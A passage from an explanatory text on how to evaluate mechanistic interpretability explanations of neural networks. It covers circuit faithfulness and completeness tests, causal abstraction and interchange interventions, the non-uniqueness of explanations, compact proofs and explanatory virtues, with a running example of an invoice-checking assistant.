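should be small for every choice of K. Minimality requires that for every part v of the circuit there is some K for which

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

is large. In the example, a circuit containing both routes passes this test. Removing a piece of the first route does nothing while the second route works, but it lowers the score from 1 to 0 once the second route is gone.

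A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit's score and the model's. But when they built subsets one head at a time, each time adding the head that widened the gap most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test. Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same kind of worst-case search when decomposing a model's parameters. All 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by only about 1%.

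The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without a group of heads that lower the right name's score. Its F was within 0.1 of the whole model's, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the full circuit. The simpler circuit did much worse than the full one on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. Both circuits did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

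By Craver and Kaplan's standard, the backup heads add little to an explanation of why the model wrote "Mary" in an ordinary run, but they are very important to an engineer who wants to stop the model from copying names.

### The method changes the score

The 87% figure depends on how the researchers disabled the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by repeating the test in other ways. Researchers can replace a head's activity with zeros, with an average or with its activity on another prompt. They can do this to a whole head or only to a connection between two heads, and at every word or only at certain positions. Seven earlier studies of circuits and related mechanisms had each used a different combination of these choices.

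Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so the fairest test is arguably to cut the connections outside it at the specified positions. In that test the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues say such results would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

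The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit scores 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (50% + 200%) ÷ 2, or 125%. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher figures than the first, which Wang and colleagues had used. The percentages varied widely between prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

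Some of these choices have no right answer. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing the connection's activity with zeros destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If the replacement is activity from another input, the connection doesn't count, because the positions are the same and the information is preserved. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits and judged that none fully recovered the right one. They had defined the right circuit using zeros, while the methods used activity from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues removed this mismatch, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

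Choosing a replacement is therefore much like choosing a contrast for a why-question. Replacing heads with zeros tests an explanation of why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" rather than anything else, including words that are not names, while replacing them with averages over sentences about other people tests an explanation of why it wrote "Mary" rather than "John". A circuit that is complete for the second question may be incomplete for the first.

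Scores become more erratic when researchers explain a single answer to an ordinary question. The usual measure is

(circuit's performance − performance on a corrupted prompt) ÷ (model's performance − performance on a corrupted prompt)

where the corrupted prompt lacks the information needed to answer. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, Wu and Barez found a performance of −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The measure then gives about 2.2, although the circuit is further from the model than the corrupted prompt is. They propose

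1 − |model − circuit| ÷ |model − corrupted prompt|

with any negative result counted as 0. This circuit then scores 0. By their measure, circuits containing 1.3% of a small Llama model's connections recovered on average about 60% of its performance on a question from MMLU, the collection of exam questions. That is a lot for so few connections, but it leaves some 40% unexplained.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

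A faithful circuit shows which parts matter but does not confirm what they compute. The theory of causal abstraction provides a test for that, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present the theory, one writes the explanation as an algorithm with its own variables and states which activity in the network corresponds to each variable. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. If i is a change to the network, then

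translation of (network's state after i) = algorithm's state after (translation of i)

Suppose that a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or start with a different pair. All these algorithms give the same answers, so testing the network on more sums would never tell them apart. Suppose someone claims that a certain group of units holds the sum of the first two numbers. To test this, we run the network on 4 + 6 + 9 and record the activity of those units. We then run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace their activity with the recorded activity. This is an interchange intervention. The answer depends on what the units hold:

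| What the units hold | Its value for 4 + 6 + 9 | Answer to 1 + 2 + 3 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First number + second | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Second number + third | 15 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| First number + third | 13 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| The whole sum | 19 | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | – | 6 |

If the network answers 13, the claim passes the test. Researchers repeat the test for many pairs of inputs and report the share that give the predicted answer, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. Swapping "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a similar test, but in an interchange intervention the algorithm predicts an exact answer for every swap.

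A variable can span several units. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that checks whether two binary digits, a and b, match. One unit computes max(0, a − b) and another computes max(0, b − a). Both units are 0 if the digits match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. If one unit is 0, the other is still needed to tell whether the digits match. If an invoice assistant compared account numbers in a similar way, a correct explanation would have to treat each such pair of units as one variable.

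### Several algorithms for one network

Passing these tests would settle how a network works if only one explanation could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 only if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

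There are several ways to work out, from simpler steps, whether exactly one of two digits is 1. One is to check that at least one digit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "1 then 0" and for "0 then 1", and answer yes if either is present. The researchers used two methods to look for explanations of this kind.

They first tested every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. On average, they could label each circuit's units with simple logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then searched the network for places that matched either of two candidate algorithms under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

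The median number of explanations found by the first route rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

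The results from the first route somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the 85 circuits only had to give the right answers with everything else removed. The completeness test would probably eliminate many of them. But the 159 matches had already passed an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Something similar has happened outside such exhaustive searches. In 2023 and 2024, two groups studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and published explanations that both seemed valid but described inconsistent mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites this case to argue that researchers need better criteria for choosing between explanations.

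Different networks can also do a task equally well with different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, all with 100% accuracy. Ten of them needed a circuit of two units to pass interchange tests at least 90% of the time, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. A circuit found in one version of the invoice assistant may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the two behave identically.

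### Does it matter if the explanation isn't unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Alternatively, researchers could set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states or to pass several independent kinds of test.

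Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations even when they kept the purpose and the type of explanation fixed. Williams and colleagues defend using several explanations for different purposes, but that doesn't fully account for these conflicts.

Some of the conflicts may be harmless. If two units always carry the same information, it makes little practical difference which one an explanation assigns a variable to. Conflicts matter more when two explanations imply different results in a case that nobody has tried. Researchers can then try that case, but this will not always distinguish between explanations in a network as small as the one for "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs apart from noise. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, so experiments can eliminate more explanations, but there are also far more to eliminate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge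 that their findings may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction depends on a map from a network's activity to the algorithm's variables, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can connect the same network and algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which represent variables as straight directions in the space of activity, but the theory does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

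The proof makes assumptions that the researchers consider fairly weak, including that different inputs produce different hidden activity and that hidden activity can produce every possible output. Suppose the network that adds three numbers has memorised every answer and never computes a partial sum. Because its activity still differs for every input, a powerful enough map can recover the three input numbers from that activity, add the first two itself and output the result as the network's variable. Because hidden activity can produce every output, the map can also find activity that makes the network give the required answer when someone swaps that variable's value. The explanation passes every test even though the map, not the network, computed the partial sum.

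Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. They took untrained language models from the open Pythia family, with random weights, and looked for the algorithm that picks the right name. With powerful maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. The problem is the same as with a probe that computes a board position itself, except that here an intervention test does not reveal it.

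Philosophers met this difficulty earlier, with a theory that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping turns the system's states into the computation's states. Geiger and colleagues recount that "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this theory was too permissive. In the 1990s, Chalmers proposed that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new result shows that even this requirement is not enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

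Allowing only linear maps removes this problem, but there is evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable researchers are looking for. More flexible maps raise this risk. In one test, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check carefully for false pathways.

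Geiger and colleagues suggest discussing which maps to allow in connection with generalisation and prediction. Testing a map on inputs not used to fit it would detect one that had only memorised its examples, but not one that had learned to do the addition, since that map would also work on new numbers.

Comparison with an untrained network is a useful further check, as it is for saliency maps and autoencoders. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy. This suggests reporting how complex a map had to be along with its accuracy, although the finding doesn't establish how much complexity is too much.

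### Turning an explanation into a proof

Another test is whether an explanation makes it easier to prove something about a model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this test using very small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

Suppose a model is given a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists would prove exactly how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works, but would take a lot of computation. Now suppose someone explains that the model attends almost entirely to the largest number and copies it. If the position of the numbers makes no difference, a proof can check that the model attends far more to the larger number in each pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that it copies each of the 64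 numbers correctly. For lists of ten numbers, there are still only 2,016 pairs to compare, although there are over a billion billion possible lists.

Such a proof gives a lower bound, a level that the model's accuracy certainly reaches. The method scores an explanation by two qualities of the proof:

- Compactness is how little computation the proof needs.
- Tightness is how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one.

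If a model is 99% accurate, a proof that it is at least 95% accurate gives a much tighter bound than a proof that it is at least 30% accurate. A proof that skips more calculations usually gives a looser bound. A better explanation allows a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

This test penalises omissions. If an explanation leaves out something the model relies on, the proof has to assume the worst possible effect, which lowers the bound. The authors therefore propose grading an explanation's faithfulness by how tight the bound is. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it.

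The worst-case assumption is also the method's main weakness. A trained network deviates from any neat description in many small ways, with no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose there are 100 deviations of 0.01 each, pointing in random directions. They would typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 1. The paper describes this build-up of errors as a key obstacle and suggests that future work might replace strict guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

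The original experiments used transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Later papers from 2024 and 2025 applied the method further. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative proofs about much larger models an open problem and a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations.

Besides the model's size, a further difficulty for the invoice assistant is that a proof needs a precise statement of what the model should do and for which inputs. "The largest number in the list" is precise, but nobody has a formal definition of a suspicious invoice. One could prove something narrower, such as that the assistant never pays when two twelve-digit numbers in a fixed format differ. That proof would support an explanation of how the assistant compares the numbers, but not of how it deals with an apologetic letter about a new bank.

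### Virtues of a good explanation

Since several explanations can pass the same test, researchers need reasons to prefer one to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such reasons from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. They draw on Bayesian reasoning, on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, on the physicist David Deutsch and on Hempel and Oppenheim's account of laws. To be considered at all, an explanation must first meet the four conditions that they set for mechanistic interpretability. The main virtues are these:

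| Virtue | What it requires of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It makes the behaviour already observed probable |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions and rules out many possible observations |
| Fruitfulness | It makes new observations probable |
| Simplicity | It needs few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Unification | It connects different observations |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it would make it worse |
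| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

They define most of these mathematically. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(observed data | E) − complexity of E

"The assistant asked because it is cautious" is easy to adjust to fit whatever the assistant does. If it pays a similar invoice the next day without asking, one can say that it must have felt less cautious. "It asks whenever the numbers differ" would be proved wrong if the assistant paid an invoice without asking when the numbers differed.

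To measure how well an explanation connects observations x₁ to xₙ, they compare the probability it gives them jointly with the probability it would give if they were unrelated:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose an explanation implies that the assistant checks account numbers and telephone numbers by the same mechanism, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to that mechanism working. The probability that both checks work is then 0.5, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.25. The ratio is 2, so its logarithm is positive. For an explanation with two independent mechanisms, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0. These formulas need explanations that assign probabilities to what a model does. Few published circuits do that, so researchers still have to judge most of the virtues informally.

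Which explanation is simplest can also depend on the kind of simplicity measured. Identifying one active feature out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and one out of 34 million takes about 25. If an autoencoder with a million features describes some activity using 12 of them, and one with 34 million uses 10, the larger autoencoder's description has fewer features but is longer, at about 250 bits compared with 240. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead of counting active features helps researchers choose an autoencoder's size and avoid splitting features needlessly.

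They rate four kinds of method by how well each takes the virtues into account. The simplest, clustering, sorts a model's inputs or activity into groups and treats each group alike. Some of their ratings are:

| Virtue | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces causes step by step | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Makes testable predictions | Good | Good | Good | Good |
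| Appeals to general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

Sparse autoencoders score lower partly because some of their features have little effect on what the model does, so researchers can add or change these features without being proved wrong. Circuits score poorly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming beetles without learning how the species evolved or interact. They consider compact proofs the most promising of the four methods, but these only evaluate explanations, which researchers must first find by another method.

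### Truth or usefulness?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation is more likely to be correct the more of these virtues it has. The case is strongest for fruitfulness, because an explanation that someone has adjusted to fit known results will often fail on new ones. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on new examples. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. When they added a sentence mentioning Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The circuit therefore predicted a failure that was not apparent from the model's ordinary successes, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, and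 that they do not fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases.

Simplicity is weaker evidence that an explanation is true. When two explanations fit equally well, the simpler one deserves somewhat more trust because there were fewer chances to adjust it to the data. But training does not optimize for mechanisms that are easy to describe, and it may produce backups and shortcuts that a simple explanation leaves out. The simpler version of the name-picking circuit was as faithful as the full one but easier to prove incomplete. Simplicity mainly helps people understand and use an explanation.

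Unification indicates truth only if the model uses one mechanism for many tasks. If the invoice assistant checks account numbers and postal addresses with separate mechanisms, an explanation that merges the two is easier to remember but wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, but an explanation can be useful without describing how the model normally works. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Others replied, as Méloux and colleagues recount, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants the assistant to stop paying forged invoices, but if the pathway was dormant on Tuesday, it doesn't explain to the employee why the assistant queried a payment that day.
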